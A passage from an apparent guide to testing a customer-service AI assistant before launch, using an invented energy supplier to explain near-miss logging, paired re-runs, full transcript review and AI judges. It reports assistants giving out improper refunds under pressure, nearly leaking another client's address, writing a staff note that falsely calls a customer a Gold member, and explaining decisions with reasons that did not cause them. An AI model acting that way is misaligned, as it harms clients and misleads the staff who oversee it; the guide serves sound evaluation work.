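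- **What would have followed without it?** The tester would have received the address. If the other client were hiding from a violent former partner, the harm could be critical.

The last answer is a guess until someone tests it. Engineers can replay the conversation with an address in Church Lane and see whether the reply gets through. For the £40 refund, they can restart the imitation payment system and let the assistant repeat its request. If the payment goes through, the supplier has a confirmed failure.

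### Too many reports

A sceptical engineer might say that this log will bury the real failures in noise, and evidence from mining gives her some support. *Learning from Workers' Near-miss Reports to Improve Organizational Management* (Haas, Demich and McGuire, 2020) describes a mining company whose workers recorded 249 near misses in one quarter. The paper notes that most mining companies require such reports, although their value, if any, is unclear.

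Sorting makes a large number of reports manageable. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, an average of 408 per working day. Its analysts give each one a broad category, combine reports of the same event, and choose which ones need detailed analysis. The hypothetical supplier has only 120 conversations to sort, and its staff already group their findings by cause.

The log will still fill with trivial entries if staff use it for every odd phrase. They should record a near miss only when they can name both the harm that would have followed and what prevented it. If the assistant calls a client "my dear", that may be worth reporting to the engineers, but it isn't a near miss because it didn't come close to harming anyone.

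Staff should list near misses and failures separately, so that neither total hides the other, but rank them together for repair. The leaked address should rank above a limerick, even though only the limerick reached the tester. Managers should not reward a low number of near misses, because the easiest way to lower the number is to stop recording them.

Near misses also affect the decision to launch. One of the supplier's release criteria is that no tester obtains a forbidden refund or another client's data. The assistant met the literal wording of this criterion in both the £40 case and the Cock Lane case. Before the session, the supplier should therefore add that a near miss fails both this criterion and the one for medical equipment. Otherwise, frequent payment system crashes could help the assistant pass.

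## When the system calls a person for the wrong reason

Suppose the invented supplier learns that the woman with the oxygen concentrator reached a person because she swore, not because of the concentrator. The conversation was a near miss, because the assistant would have offered a politer client with the same machine another £20.

The concentrator is the warranting reason, the fact in the conversation that makes a hand-over the right decision. The swearing is an incidental cue, a feature that triggers a hand-over without justifying it. Capital letters, a very long message or the word "urgent" could do the same.

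Tone can change what language models decide. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), models bargained with each other as buyers and sellers, and some had an emotion to act out. Sellers made larger concessions to angry buyers, although the economic terms stayed the same. This makes it reasonable to suspect that swearing sets off some hand-overs, but the supplier can't use the result to estimate how often, because bargaining isn't customer service and the angry buyers may have differed in more than tone.

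### What makes a reason the wrong one

A hand-over happened for the wrong reason if both of these statements are true:

- Without the warranting reason, the assistant would still have handed over.
- Without the incidental cue, it would not have.

Both are counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if one thing had been different. In the woman's case, staff can imagine that she swears just as much but her husband's radio, not the concentrator, runs all night. If she still reaches a person, the concentrator wasn't necessary. Then they can imagine that she mentions the concentrator politely. If the assistant just offers her more money, the swearing was necessary.

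There are four possible combinations:

| Hand-over without the concentrator? | Hand-over without the swearing? | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The concentrator |
| Yes | No | The swearing |
| Yes | Yes | Either alone was enough, or something else did it |
| No | No | Only the two together |

If the assistant still hands over after each separate change, staff should remove the concentrator and the swearing together. If it then stops handing over, either one was enough to trigger the hand-over. The supplier can count that as a success under its medical rule, because a polite client with a concentrator would also reach a person. The reaction to swearing still needs attention, because it will transfer clients who don't need a person. If the assistant hands over even with both removed, something else is the cause, such as transferring everybody after ten messages.

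An assistant might also hand over only when a message contains both the concentrator and the swearing. For example, it might add up signs of urgency, with each of the two contributing half of the total needed. This doesn't meet the definition of a wrong reason, because the concentrator did matter. But the assistant would still miss a polite client, so the supplier should treat the result as seriously as a wrong reason.

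Staff also have to agree on which facts warrant a hand-over. One of the supplier's four rules requires a hand-over when a client asks for a person, and the woman wrote that she was sick of explaining this to a machine. If her complaint counts as a request for a person, two facts warranted the hand-over. The supplier should decide this before looking for the cause of the hand-over, because otherwise it may choose the answer that makes the assistant look better.

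### Hand-overs that a rule requires and hand-overs that doubt justifies

Each of the supplier's rules specifies a fact that requires a hand-over, however confident the assistant is that it could sort out the bill itself. When no rule applies, the assistant may still have good reason to hand over if it is unsure of its answer. Under the criterion DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive, it should then do so if the probability of an error times the cost of that error exceeds the cost of the staff's time.

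When a rule requires a handover, staff should check that the assistant reacts to the fact the rule names. If the assistant hands over because it is unsure, they should check that it does so more often when it is more likely to be wrong. For example, a daughter writes that her mum's pump runs all night, and the assistant can't tell what kind of pump she means. That doubt is a good reason to hand over, even if the pump turns out to heat the house.

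Swearing may also be a sign of an error. If a client swears because the assistant has asked for the same meter reading three times, something has probably gone wrong. But the system should hand over because it repeated the question, so a client who patiently answers three times should reach a person too.

A model's doubt is a less dependable reason to call a person than a rule is, because language models misjudge their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred how confident eight models were from how often they handed over to a person when nobody had told them how reliable the evidence was. The models' average confidence ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. They were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and situation. GPT-5-mini's average confidence (80%) was close to its average accuracy (78%) only because large errors cancelled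 out. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loan decisions and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments.

The paper also proves that a constant overestimate lowers the model's effective threshold by the same amount. The threshold in the earlier refund example was 75%, so an assistant that overestimates its chance of being right by ten points will hand over only when its true chance is below 65%. At a true chance of 70%, it pays the refund, which costs an average of £6 (30% of £20), when a hand-over would have cost £5. An extra pound hardly matters, but the same misjudgement about a ventilator could, which is a good argument for leaving decisions about medical equipment to a rule.

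The supplier can ask the assistant to record the type of reason for each hand-over. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for how people and AI agents should share work, has an agent name a category when it declines to act, such as insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies or a limit on its authority. A £300 refund would come under the limit on authority and the unidentified pump under insufficient evidence. Such labels would help staff sort hand-overs, but only if the assistant reports its reasons accurately.

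### How 90% becomes 64%

Suppose the invented assistant hands over 36 of the 40 conversations that call for it, or 90%. The supplier finds that the assistant reacted to the reason that warranted a handover in 24 of the 40 and overlooked it in the other 16. The testers swore in 12 of those 16, and the assistant handed over all 12. It missed the four in which they stayed polite.

Let r be the share of conversations in which the assistant reacts to the warranting reason, and c the share of the remaining ones in which the client shows the cue. The hand-over rate is then

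r + (1 − r) × c.

In the session, the hand-over rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.90. If only 10% of real clients swear, the rate falls to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, even though the assistant hasn't changed. If 200 of every 10,000 real conversations call for a hand-over, the assistant will miss 72 of them, rather than the 20 the supplier expected from the session.

Testers could easily swear more than clients do. They are playing people in desperate situations, the supplier has told some of them to be hostile, and they will never have to speak to the staff again.

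The calculation rests on three assumptions. The first is that the assistant recognises a real client's warranting reason as often as a tester's, although real clients may describe their machines less clearly. The second is that swearing always triggers a hand-over and no other cue does. The third is that clients whose reason the assistant overlooks swear as often as anyone else. They may well swear more, because being ignored gives them more cause to. The rate is 72% if 30% of them swear and 60% if none do.

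The 80 conversations that don't call for a hand-over can reveal the fault. If swearing always triggers a hand-over, it will do so in these conversations too, and staff may notice that every needless hand-over contains a swear word. But testers submitting a meter reading rarely have a reason to swear, so the session may contain very few such cases. The coordinator can fix this by assigning tone separately from the facts, so that half the clients in each group swear. The same assistant would then make 40 needless hand-overs out of 80, compared with the supplier's limit of 8.

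### How to find the cause with paired re-runs

In a paired re-run, staff repeat a conversation with one feature changed to see whether that feature caused the system's decision. The supplier could do this for each of the 36 hand-overs:

1. A colleague who hasn't seen the assistant's explanation marks the warranting reason and every possible cue in the transcript.
2. She writes three new versions of the client's messages: one without the cues, one without the warranting reason and one without either. She replaces details instead of deleting them, so "oxygen concentrator" becomes "radio" and the message stays about as long as it was.
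3. Engineers restore the frozen version and the test account to their state just before the hand-over. They load the earlier messages and send the new one.
4. Software repeats this ten times for each version, including the original, and counts the hand-overs.
5. Staff compare the counts.

For the woman with the concentrator, the supplier might find:

| Version of her last message | Hand-overs in 10 runs |
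|---|---|
| Original | 10 |
| Polite, with the concentrator | 1 |
| Rude, with a radio | 9 |
| Polite, with a radio | 0 |

The assistant hands her over to a person when she is rude and almost never when she is polite, regardless of what runs all night. But the polite version leaves out the rejected refund and the complaint about machines as well as the swearing. Staff can find out which of the three mattered by putting them back one at a time. This is worth doing only for conversations where the polite version fails, because testing every combination of four features would take 16 versions.

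Staff need the repeats because the assistant's replies vary. Suppose the assistant hands over a certain conversation half the time, whatever the client's tone. If staff run the rude and polite versions once each, there is a 25% chance that only the rude one leads to a hand-over, which would make the swearing seem to be the cause. With ten runs of each, they would see about five hand-overs per version.

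Results that vary this much are common. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models from 2025 four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench. GPT-5 completed 92% of the retail tasks at least once but 58% on all four attempts, so about a third had mixed results. Some of this variation may have come from the simulated customer, who could also say different things each time. A paired re-run avoids this source of variation by keeping the client's words fixed.

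The supplier needs 1,440 replies to run four versions of each of the 36 conversations ten times. At GOV.UK Chat's average speed, software would collect them in a little over four hours. Writing the versions takes longer and is easy to do badly. If the colleague changes "£20 is a bloody insult" to "I am dissatisfied with the sum offered", she removes the swearing but also makes the client sound like a solicitor. A second person should check that each version still reads like something a client would type.

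*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a comparison of this kind using OpenAI's health assistant. One invented patient reported suicidal thoughts, and the assistant should have shown a message about crisis support. The message appeared in none of 16 replies when the patient's description included normal medical findings, and in all 16 when the researchers removed those findings, although the danger was the same. Here an irrelevant feature suppressed the safeguard instead of triggering it. Anyone who tested only descriptions without medical findings would have concluded that the safeguard worked every time.

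### Why the assistant's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the assistant why it handed over, or reading the note it writes for the staff, would take much less work but may not reveal the real reason. If the note reads "client's husband uses an oxygen concentrator", the supplier might conclude that the rule worked. But a language model that writes the note after the decision has access to the whole conversation, and may cite the fact that best fits the rules even if something else caused the transfer. A separate program that detects angry language may have started the transfer, and the model may have no record of that.

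*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) shows that a convincing explanation can accompany a bad decision. A conventional statistical program first scored transactions for fraud. An agent built on Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, then reviewed the score and other evidence and gave a verdict with written reasons. On 60 synthetic transactions, half of them fraudulent, the program alone was right 43 times and the agent 39 times. The agent changed the program's verdict in eight cases and was wrong in six of them, each time with a coherent explanation.

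In one case, the agent called the program's score "the strongest piece of evidence" but went against it because the transaction resembled a legitimate example more closely than a fraudulent one. The transaction was fraudulent. The agent could have passed any of the 60 cases to a person but never did.

Eight changed verdicts are very few, and the model is old. The study also didn't test whether the explanations named the true causes of the decisions. They may have, since the agent mentioned the resemblance to a legitimate example in all eight cases. The supplier can therefore learn from the study only that a decision can be wrong even when its explanation is sensible.

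An experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju addresses the question of causes more directly. They trained a small model to read a figure for the reliability of the evidence, calculate the expected cost of an error and decide whether to hand over to a person. It made the right decision almost every time. When they removed the figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and followed the same steps. It then made the right decision about 84% of the time overall, but only 48% to 68% of the time when an error cost four times as much as a hand-over. The arithmetic was still correct, so someone reading only the explanations would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

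The assistant's explanation is still useful for deciding where to look first. If its note says that the client was abusive and doesn't mention the concentrator, the supplier has good reason to do a paired re-run, but it should do one even if the note does mention the concentrator.

### Scores that count only the outcome

Ordinary scoring misses hand-overs made for the wrong reason. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into programs that check conversations, includes a check for whether a hand-over was warranted and whether the assistant's last reply made one. If the two answers match, the conversation passes. The conversation with the woman with the concentrator would pass, even though the assistant handed it over for the wrong reason. The scores that Atreya and colleagues report for NatWest's assistant, measured with trigger phrases, don't separate right reasons from wrong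 ones either.

Cao and colleagues measured how much such scoring can miss. They used a language model to check whether conversations that τ-bench had scored as successes met six requirements. The assistant had to follow the company's policy, describe that policy correctly, report data accurately, do what it claimed to have done, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. Depending on the model and the kind of task, 27% to 78% of the successes broke at least one requirement. The paper calls these "corrupt successes". Not counting them as successes lowered GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks from 79% to 58%, and Mistral-Large-3's on airline tasks from 40% to 9%.

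People then read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. They read only conversations the checking model had flagged, so the model may have missed others. The paper also counts every violation equally, though an unanswered question is much less serious than a forbidden refund. Only some of the violations involved hand-overs, so the 27% to 78% range does not estimate how often assistants hand over for the wrong reason.

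The benchmark gave full marks to conversations in which GPT-5 transferred customers needlessly or without answering their question first. In another conversation, a simulated airline customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The assistant looked up her account, which listed a regular membership, but its note to the staff called her a Gold member and asked them to consider an exception. The benchmark scored this as a success because the assistant had looked up the account and changed nothing in the database. A member of staff who trusted the note might have given her compensation she wasn't owed.

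A misleading note could also harm the woman with the concentrator, even though she reached a person. If the note mentions only her anger about a £20 refund, the colleague might apologise, offer her £40 and close the chat without asking what happens to her husband if the power goes off.

### Which hand-overs staff could rescue at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports a field experiment at Alibaba that compared what happened after different kinds of hand-over. It covers 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. The company randomly chose some workers to supervise an AI agent that handled simple requests, while the others dealt with every chat themselves. One monitoring program started a technical hand-over when a request went beyond what the agent could do. Another started an emotional hand-over when it detected wording that suggested frustration.

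The researchers compared each of these chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start:

| Outcome, compared with similar chats handled by people | Technical hand-overs (4,879 chats) | Emotional hand-overs (954 chats) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | 19.1% longer | 40.8% longer |
| Customers who came back about the same problem within a week | No clear difference | 6 percentage points more |
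| Rating out of five | No clear difference | 0.93 points lower |

Workers also seemed to make less effort after an emotional hand-over. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. A language model rated their messages as proactive in 44% of the emotional cases and 57.5% of the technical ones, but as about equally empathetic in both. The researchers suggest that workers put in less effort when they think a chat is beyond saving.

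The experiment randomised who worked with the AI agent, not which kind of hand-over a chat received. The researchers compared the kinds by matching chats on features such as the subject, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's past record. But every customer in an emotional hand-over had become frustrated during the chat, while the matched customers had only started out in a similar mood. People who lose their temper may give low ratings whoever serves them. Ratings were also 0.86 points lower in chats that the AI agent finished alone, so the low ratings after emotional hand-overs may have more to do with the agent than with the staff.

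A frustrated customer may well need a person, so Alibaba's emotional hand-overs weren't necessarily made for the wrong reason. But they show the risk of the supplier relying on anger to find its medical cases. The woman would have to become angry before anyone helped her, and the colleague who took over might see her as a difficult customer who wants more money.

### Should it count against launch?

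The case for counting a wrong-reason hand-over as a miss goes like this:

1. The supplier uses the session to predict how the assistant will treat real clients.
2. A hand-over that depended on swearing is evidence only about clients who swear.
3. Many clients with medical equipment won't swear.
4. If the assistant misses one of them, somebody could come to serious harm.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because the supplier has no other reason to care how the assistant treats twelve people pretending to be clients. The second follows from the definition, as long as the cause found through the paired re-runs is correct. The fourth is true of the medical rule but weaker for some of the others, since a client with a £51 refund loses only some time if the assistant misses her.

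The third premise depends on facts that the supplier doesn't have before launch. Real clients might be ruder than the testers, which would raise the hand-over rate above 90%. But the supplier would then be relying on clients' rudeness to keep them safe, and clients who never swear would still be at risk. These may include elderly people and people writing in a second language who don't want to cause trouble.

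If the argument is right, the supplier should count hand-overs differently. One of its release criteria is at least 38 hand-overs in 40 conversations. An assistant that made 39 would pass, even if swearing caused 12 of them. The supplier could instead use the polite versions of the 40 conversations and count each one only if the assistant hands over in, say, at least nine of ten runs. The same assistant would then score 27 and fail.

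The woman needed a person and got one, but the cause of the hand-over still matters because it helps to predict the results for clients who haven't written in yet. The supplier shouldn't mark the assistant down for bad reasoning as such. The wrong cause would do little damage if the cue nearly always accompanied the reason that justifies a transfer. For example, an assistant might react to the word "ventilator" without any sign of understanding what the machine is for. It would rightly transfer most people who use the word, and occasionally somebody asking about a kitchen fan. A manager who cares only about results would need evidence that swearing and oxygen concentrators go together as reliably as that.

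Handing over every client who swears causes problems, even if angry clients are better off with a person too. Of the 9,800 clients in every 10,000 who don't need a hand-over, 10% swear, so the staff receive 980 needless hand-overs, which cost £4,900 at £5 each. The staff also receive 128 clients who do need one. These make up only about one in nine of the people in the queue, so somebody with a ventilator may have to wait behind several people who are angry about a late fee. Clients will also learn that they can reach a person by swearing.

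The supplier may still decide that it wants angry clients to reach its staff, in which case it should write a fifth rule that says so. The evidence from Alibaba suggests that it should transfer these clients early. Anger would then warrant a hand-over on its own, but a hand-over caused by anger would still not show that the medical rule works.

Before repairing the fault, engineers need to know which part of the system caused it. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service assistant in public use whose hand-overs depend on the state of the conversation. Its engineers trace each failure to a particular step and change one part at a time. When they retrained only the model that makes the final choice and left the document-ranking part unchanged, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 90.5% on 200 test conversations. The invented supplier can similarly switch off its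 anger monitor, if it has one, and run the woman's original message again.

Leaving the monitor switched off would stop the needless hand-overs, but it would also lower the hand-over rate for clients who need a person from 64% to 60%, because the monitor was catching a few of them by accident, so the supplier should not treat this as a repair. The engineers should first get the assistant to recognise the equipment more often. If it did so 95% of the time, the hand-over rate would reach 95% even for polite clients, and the supplier could then decide separately what to do about the swearing.

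## Why complete transcripts are kept and read

The invented supplier's engineers can trace the woman's hand-over to an anger monitor only if they have a record of what each part of the system did. She would have seen the same apology and transfer in the chat window whatever had caused them. The supplier therefore keeps a complete transcript of every test conversation, including everything the client couldn't see.

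### What a complete transcript holds

| Part of the record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Messages, with their times | What did the client write, and how long did she wait? |
| System prompt and other instructions | What was the assistant supposed to do? |
| Text before and after each filter | Did the language model receive what the client wrote? |
| Documents retrieved | Did a wrong answer come from the documents or from the model? |
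| Actions requested, and their results | Did any money move? |
| Draft replies that the client never saw | What would the model have done on its own? |
| The part that started a hand-over | Was it the model, a filter or a monitor? |
| Version of every part | Can engineers repeat the conversation? |
| The tester's notes and the grade | What did the tester expect, and who judged the result? |

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide such a record into inputs, execution and outputs. They count the grade as an output because graders make mistakes too. They also warn that a system's inputs can be hard to reconstruct because its instructions come from several places. For example, the supplier's engineers wrote the system prompt, but the language model's provider may add its own instructions.

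The record of the woman's conversation might look like this:

| Time | Event in the log | Did the client see it? | Reader's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The client asks why her payment rose from £90 to £140 | Yes | |
| 14:02:12 | The account lookup returns an estimated reading and two real ones that she sent last month | No | The assistant now has what it needs |
| 14:02:19 | The assistant explains the estimate and asks for a real reading | Yes | First mistake about the bill |
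| 14:04:05 | After she objects that she has sent it twice, the assistant apologises and offers £20 | Yes | It still ignores the two readings |
| 14:05:31 | She swears at the offer, mentions her husband's oxygen concentrator and complains about machines | Yes | The warranting reason appears |
| 14:05:32 | The anger monitor scores her message at 0.93, above its limit of 0.80, and starts a transfer | No | The monitor made the decision |
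| 14:05:38 | The language model finishes a reply offering another £20, which the software discards | No | First mistake about the medical rule |
| 14:05:39 | A fixed message tells her that a colleague will take over | Yes | |
| 14:05:44 | The model writes a note for the staff that cites the concentrator | No | It comes after the decision |

The medical rule did not work. The hidden events show that the monitor started the transfer before the model had finished its reply, and that the reply offered the client more money. Somebody who read only what the client saw could believe that the rule had worked.

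Even this record doesn't fully explain the transfer. The monitor gives a single score, so readers can't tell whether the swearing, the rejected refund or the complaint about machines raised it. If the language model had started the transfer itself, the log would contain its decision and perhaps its explanation, but not necessarily the cause. In both cases the supplier still needs paired re-runs, and staff can use the transcript to choose which conversations to re-run.

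### Why the supplier reads all 120

Every transcript needs to be read because testers can report only what they notice. Suppose that 30 of the invented session's conversations contained a failure and the testers flagged 20 of them. They missed some of the other ten because a false statement about late fees sounded plausible, and others because the assistant paid a refund twice and only the payment records showed it. They also flagged none of the 12 hand-overs triggered by swearing, because a person joined the chat each time, as the rules required, and the conversations looked right.

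If the supplier read only the flagged conversations, it would see 20 of these 42. Reading only the conversations that clients disliked would have a similar drawback. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026), a study of customer-service chatbots, examined the 100 conversations with the lowest satisfaction scores and found that the most common cause of failure, at 44%, was that the assistant had misunderstood important details or what the customer wanted. This is a sensible way to learn why customers are unhappy, but it would probably miss a conversation in which a customer talked the assistant into an undeserved refund, because that customer would be pleased with the result.

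A random sample avoids that bias but can easily miss rare problems. Suppose that 5 of the 120 transcripts contain a certain problem and staff read 20 at random, leaving 100 unread. The first of the five has a 100 in 120 chance of being among the unread ones. If it is, the second has a 99 in 119 chance, and so on. The chance that staff miss all five is

(100/120) × (99/119) × (98/118) × (97/117) × (96/116) ≈ 0.40.

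Reading 60 transcripts would reduce this to 3%, but staff would still see only half of the problem conversations on average. If a problem occurred only once, a sample of 20 would miss it five times out of six.

The supplier has time to read every transcript. At eight minutes each, 120 transcripts take one reader 16 hours. Two readers can each finish in two of the three days the timetable allows, then spend the third comparing notes and ranking the findings.

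### How two readers work

Each reader first goes through the transcripts in a different random order, without seeing the other's notes or the testers' flags, and writes down anything odd in plain words. They don't use categories yet, because a reader with a list of seven kinds of failure tends to find those seven. Once they have notes on about 30 transcripts, they agree on a set of categories and definitions, then assign the categories separately.

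*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) provides some evidence for this order. Two AI annotators reviewed 1,000 transcripts, and they agreed far more often when they first noted specific signals and then judged the conversation from those signals than when they judged the raw transcript directly. The gain may be smaller for human readers.

Vague categories cause disagreement even among careful readers. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a study that sorts the failures of AI agents, initial agreement was only moderate, largely because some cases fell on the boundary between categories and the finer categories were interpreted inconsistently. The invented supplier could have the same trouble with "wrong advice" and "false promise", since telling a client that she can reclaim a fee within 60 days is arguably both. The definitions should make clear which category to use when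 both fit.

To measure agreement, the readers can use Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose both readers review 120 transcripts. They both mark 32 as problems and 72 as sound, while the first reader alone marks another 10 as problems and the second alone marks another 6. They agree on 104 of the 120, or 87%. The first reader marked 35% of the transcripts as problems and the second 32%, so they would have agreed on about 56% if each had marked the same number at random. Kappa is therefore 0.70.

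Percent agreement alone can mislead. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), pairs of paid online annotators rated 53 transcripts for signs of manipulation between AI agents. They agreed on 68% of the answers in one part of the task and 76% in the other, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.27 for the first and 0.14 for the second. These figures imply that chance would have produced agreement of about 56% and 72%, so the ratings in the second part were less reliable despite the higher percentage. Two of the *EduWild* (2026) researchers reached a kappa of 0.71 when they sorted 45 conversations with chatbots that teachers had set up, using 29 categories, but they knew the categories much better than a briefly hired annotator would.

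The supplier's readers next discuss the 16 transcripts on which they disagree and decide that 10 contain real problems, which brings the total to 42. The first reader had marked seven of those 10 and the second reader the other three, so each would have missed real problems working alone.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of how many problems both readers missed. The second reader found 32 of the first reader's 39 real problems, or 82%. If her three extra finds are also 82% of what the first reader overlooked, fewer than one problem remains. This estimate will be too low if some problems are hard for anyone to see. For example, if both readers had seen only the visible chat, they would have missed all 12 wrong-reason hand-overs, and their results would have shown no disagreement about them.

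Finally, the readers mark the earliest wrong step in each problem conversation, because later mistakes often follow from it. The woman lost her temper after the assistant asked for a reading it already had. If engineers fixed that, she might have stayed calm, but the assistant would still fail a calm client with a concentrator. The readers should therefore find the earliest wrong step for each harm separately. Here, those steps are the request at 14:02:19 for the bill and the discarded reply at 14:05:38 for the medical rule.

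### What reading found in an airline test

Kirgis and colleagues applied this kind of reading to the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They had results for 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their strict score was the share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts.

The researchers began with tasks that nearly every assistant failed and tasks that better models failed more often than weaker ones, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. Two language models then read transcripts of failed attempts alongside the policy and the expected answer, and judged whether the assistant had deserved to fail. Afterwards, the researchers checked each task themselves.

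Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price of a ticket but not the cabin.

Without the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so hardly any assistant could pass them consistently. Anyone who had seen only the scores would have blamed the assistants. But the judging models reviewed only failed attempts, so they could not find tasks that assistants had passed undeservedly. Cao and colleagues found corrupt successes on the same benchmark, which suggests that such passes exist and that 40.0% may not be the right figure either.

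The transcripts also showed a difference between assistants with similar scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for something the policy forbade. An AI judge counted how often each assistant gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. Both models are old now, but a supplier choosing between two assistants that can each pay out £50 would want to know which gives in more easily.

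A team at Amazon had independently checked the same 50 tasks and flagged 24. It agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 (kappa = 0.64). The AI judges caught nearly all the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues had flagged, but they also flagged many sound ones. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks in total, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. The AI judges were therefore useful for deciding what to read first, but they couldn't replace human reading.

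The invented supplier's own test could contain similar faults. Suppose a tester's case sheet gives the refund due as exactly £50 and lists the case among the 40 that call for a hand-over. The rule requires a hand-over only above £50, so an assistant that paid the refund itself would be right but would be marked wrong.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found costly errors that scores on airline tasks did not show. They ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, and used a language model to search the logs for four of the benchmarks. One assistant refunded $200 when its instructions allowed $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. In a pass-or-fail score, these errors count the same as a task the assistant left unfinished.

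Both examples come from an agent whose results the researchers later discarded. The official version of the agent came with sample conversations to learn from, and when the researchers analyzed the logs, they found that these included examples from the test itself. By then they had spent about $1,000 running the agent. The leak makes the agent's scores meaningless, but the wrong refund and the wrong charge are still evidence that such errors occur, though not of how often.

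Kapoor and colleagues also checked samples of the language model's flags on three benchmarks and found that between 87% and 100% were correct. They did not measure how many cases it had missed, because that would have required reading long transcripts in which it had flagged nothing. They also could not tell whether an assistant would have succeeded without a particular error or would have made another one later. Engineers have to correct the error and rerun the rest of the conversation to find that out.

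### When there are too many to read

If the supplier also runs 5,000 conversations with simulated clients, one person would need 667 hours to read them all at eight minutes each. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative. Its steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, explore some by hand, narrow the question, build a scanner, check it against human readings and use the results. A scanner is any automated method of finding a pattern in logs, from a keyword search to a language model with detailed instructions. Most of the paper's contributors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and the others come from American government, universities and research groups.

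For reading by hand, they recommend sampling transcripts from each outcome, and both short and long ones. They also suggest including cases that barely passed or failed, and cases where repeated attempts had different results. The supplier would read some successful hand-overs as well as missed ones, and some conversations of three messages as well as thirty. To cover more ground, readers can look at only the beginning and end of some transcripts, or the five messages on either side of an important moment.

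Rare but serious cases need a larger share of the sample than chance would give them. If 2% of the 5,000 simulated clients depend on medical equipment, a random sample of 200 would contain about four of them. The supplier could instead read all 100 medical conversations and 100 of the others. If it finds problems in 10 of the medical conversations and 5 of the others, it should report an overall rate of 5.1% (0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 5%) rather than the sample's 7.5%, because medical cases make up half of the sample but only 2% of all conversations.

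A scanner can then look through the rest. Dubois and colleagues built one after some models did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity puzzles. They read a few transcripts and found that the models sometimes refused to continue. Searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found some refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways. Similarly, if the supplier searched for "ventilator", it would miss a client who wrote about "the machine for the breathing of my mother".

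The researchers gave a language model definitions of four degrees of refusal. They advise asking a model used this way to quote the passage that supports its verdict, because language models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. An "other" category can reveal failures nobody had defined.

The next step is to compare the scanner's verdicts with those of people who haven't seen them. Dubois and colleagues report 99.0% accuracy across the four categories in their own example, but they name two different models as the scanner. They also rewrote a definition after seeing these results, then compared the new version with the same human labels. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing on transcripts that weren't used to refine the definitions, which would have been a harder test.

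Readers must also check some transcripts that the scanner did not flag. Suppose the supplier's scanner flags 300 of the 5,000 conversations, and readers confirm a problem in 240. They then read 200 of the other 4,700 at random and find problems in two. At that rate, about 47 of the unflagged conversations contain problems, so the scanner has found roughly 84% of the total. This estimate is very rough because it is based on two cases, but the supplier could not make one without reading unflagged transcripts.

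### AI judges and hand-overs

Automated judges are poorly suited to assessing hand-overs to staff. In *MM-tau-p²*, Purwar and Choudhary (2026), who both work for the customer-service company Sprinklr, had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 judge simulated conversations with phone and retail customers. In some conversations, the customer's SIM card was locked and only a member of staff could unlock it, so the assistant was right to hand over. The judges sometimes counted this as a success and sometimes as a failure, although the conversations were similar and the instructions identical.

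The researchers then rewrote the instructions to name a locked SIM card as a valid reason for a hand-over. That settled two of the contradictory cases but left three. GPT-5 had a different weakness. It accepted most hand-overs, including some that should have counted as failures, on the grounds that the assistant had tried everything it could. It gave pass rates up to 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's.

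Purwar and Choudhary document only a handful of cases and don't report how often either judge disagreed with a person. Newer models may be more consistent. But the errors were concentrated in the harder tasks, because those need a hand-over more often. Running more conversations would therefore not average the errors out.

Kirgis and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that a model which is unreliable as an assistant can still be a competent reader, since looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is easier than managing a long conversation. Results from *EduWild* support them. Its AI judge reached a kappa of 0.85 against the categories two human readers had agreed on, compared with 0.71 between the readers. The comparison somewhat favours the judge, because the readers' discussion had already removed individual mistakes from the agreed categories.

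These findings are compatible if the type of question matters, as it did at NatWest, where a model and the bank's experts agreed much better about facts than about empathy. A scanner is suited to checking whether the client mentions a device that somebody's health depends on, but judging whether a hand-over was right, and for the right reason, is better left to the two readers.

### Cost, hindsight and privacy

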